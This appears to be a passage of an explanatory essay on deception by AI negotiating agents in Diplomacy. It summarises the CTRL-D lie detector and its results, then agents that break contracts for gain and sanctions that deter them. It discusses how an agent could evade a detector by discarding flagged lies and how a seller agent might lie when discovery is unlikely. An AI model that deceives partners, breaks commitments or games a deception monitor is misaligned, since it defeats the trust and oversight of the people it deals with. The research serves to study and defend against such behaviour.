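A recipient who could pick out the lies wouldn't have to distrust everything. In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) collected data for this problem from 12 Diplomacy games in which players marked whether each of their messages was a lie. Only 842 of 17,289 messages (about 5%) were lies, so even a fairly accurate detector can flag more honest messages than lies.

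Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, test whether a proposal is too good to be true. Their detector, CTRL-D, first turns a message into a set of orders that the sender asks for and a set that it promises. It then uses Cicero's value function to compare what would happen if either player did something else, which yields three numbers:

- **Bait:** how much the recipient would gain by doing what the sender asks, if the sender kept its promise.
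- **Switch:** how much the recipient would lose, after doing what the sender asks, if the sender broke its promise.
- **Edge:** how much the sender, while breaking its promise, would gain from the recipient's cooperation.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that France asks Italy to move an army away from a border and promises to help Italy elsewhere. Italy can expect 0.20 of the final score if it agrees and France keeps its word, 0.16 if it follows its own plan and France still helps, and 0.10 if it agrees and France attacks. The attack is worth 0.22 to France if Italy's army has left and 0.15 if it hasn't. Italy has a reason to agree because it gains 0.04 by doing so if France keeps its word (the bait), but it ends up 0.10 worse off if France attacks instead (the switch). France has a reason to cheat because its attack is worth 0.07 more once Italy's army has left (the edge).

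A small neural network combines these numbers with a representation of the text. Wongkamjan and colleagues trained it on about 1,800 messages from the 12 games and tested it on 1,000 others, 80 of which were lies. Precision is the share of flagged messages that were lies, and recall is the share of lies that the detector flagged.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 |
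| CTRL-D with proposals corrected by hand | 0.960 | 0.300 |
| Peskov and colleagues' neural network | 0.263 | 0.171 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked directly | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comparing the promise with Cicero's predicted orders | 0.147 | 0.065 |

CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. With so few flags, its true precision could be between about 76% and 99%. Llama 3.1 8B found more than half of the lies but flagged 45.5% of all messages. It did barely better than random flagging, which would have had a precision of 8%. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and a current one might do much better.

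The researchers aimed for high recall, so that players would stop and think about suspicious messages, but their detector missed three quarters of the lies. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no proposal it could turn into orders. The detector therefore can't help much against false excuses, vague promises of friendship or withheld plans.

CTRL-D's only false alarm was a message in which Germany promised not to interfere with a Russian manoeuvre. Germany could have gained in the short term by breaking this promise but kept it. The three numbers indicate whether the sender has a motive to deceive, but a sender with a motive may still be honest.

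Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran CTRL-D on a Meta dataset of 40,000 games. Nobody had labelled the lies in these games, so reviewers compared the flagged promises with the orders that players later gave. The detector's precision fell to 0.727, but was still far above the 0.282 of the Llama version that compares promises with predicted orders. Checking only flagged messages can't show how many lies the detector missed.

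A sender that selects its messages could exploit these gaps. If it has a copy of the detector, it can discard every draft the detector flags and send the highest-scoring lie that remains. Even without a copy, its response model may learn that vague lies cause less suspicion. Wongkamjan and colleagues acknowledge that detection research may make future systems better at masking deception. Their test also doesn't directly apply to the seller's invented offer, which is a false factual claim rather than a broken promise.

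### How agents gain by breaking agreements

Broken promises are easier to detect once everyone can see what the sender did. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) studies whether punishing them can keep Diplomacy agents honest. Its agents exchange formal contracts instead of sentences, so nobody can dispute what an agent promised.

The agents can propose two kinds of contract. In a peace contract, two agents promise not to attack each other in the coming turn. In the more detailed kind, each agent commits to exact orders for all its units. The agents choose which contracts to propose by simulating the coming turn with and without them.

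For detailed contracts, an agent looks for the one that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. A contract that adds 0.06 to the proposer's chance of winning and 0.01 to the partner's has a product of 0.0006. One that adds 0.03 to each has a product of 0.0009, so the agent proposes the second. By using the product, the agent accounts for the partner's likely refusal without estimating its probability.

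When agents always kept their contracts, those that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as identical agents that couldn't communicate. The researchers then added agents called Conditional Deviators, which make contracts in the same way but may break them. Before moving, a Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract, compares its best move overall with its best move under the contract, and plays whichever has the higher estimated value. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as the agents that kept their contracts.

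### What punishment changes

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Binary Negotiators refuse to make any further contracts with an agent that has broken one with them. Sanctioning Agents actively work against it for the rest of the game by choosing the action with the highest value of

$$V_i - \alpha V_j$$

where $V_i$ is the sanctioning agent's own chance of winning, $V_j$ is the offender's, and $\alpha$ is 1 in the experiments. Suppose one action gives the sanctioning agent a 20% chance and the offender 25%, while another gives them 17% and 15%. The differences are −5 and +2 points, so the agent chooses the second action. It gives up three points of its own to take ten from the offender.

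Refusing further contracts after a breach greatly reduced the advantage of breaking them, and in some line-ups eliminated it. Sanctions worked better, and when most players were Sanctioning Agents, Conditional Deviators won less often than Sanctioning Agents did. A Conditional Deviator looks only one turn ahead, so its estimate of the value of cheating leaves out later retaliation.

### What remains profitable

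The researchers next looked for the best way to cheat a group of six Sanctioning Agents. Their Learned Deviator keeps every contract until the immediate gain from breaking one is above a threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate is below another. The second condition holds if the partners are weak, or if one partner is so dominant among the other players that it would probably oppose the deviator anyway. The researchers chose the thresholds by trying many combinations, with over 40,000 games for each.

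| | Peace contracts | Detailed contracts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra wins relative to a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the first break | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a break | 101 | 110 |

The best cheater found was therefore almost completely honest, and it gained very little from its few breaches. If every game has one winner, an advantage of 1.7% means winning about 14.5% of games when each of the others wins 14.3%. The cheater typically broke its word about four fifths of the way through the game, and Kramár and colleagues note that human players sometimes do the same. The Learned Deviator won just over half of the games in which it broke a contract, but it chose moments when it was already well placed, so this doesn't show how much the breaches helped.

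These defences are not completely stable. Punishing an offender reduces the punisher's own payoff, so an agent that learns from its results may stop punishing and leave it to others. If enough agents stop, breaking contracts becomes advantageous again. The researchers suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or a reputation that lasts beyond one game, could strengthen the incentive to cooperate.

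Agents that impose sanctions also need a reliable way to recognise an offence. In these experiments, an agent only had to compare the contract with the orders. When players negotiate in ordinary language, one who breaks a commitment can claim to have "typed in their order wrong, sorry!" Wongkamjan and colleagues, in their earlier study of Cicero's games, give this excuse as an example of a lie covering up a broken commitment. Sanctioning Agents would punish both the lie and an honest typing error. If they forgave both, a sender that selects messages by expected payoff would have a reason to draft excuses.

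The seller's invented offer is harder to punish because the buyer may never find out. Suppose a buyer who finds out cancels one future purchase worth 8.40 to the seller. The lie gains the seller 1.35 now, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 1.35/8.40, or about 16%. A seller whose score covers only the current deal would ignore this loss and lie anyway, while one who will never meet the buyer again has no future sale to lose.
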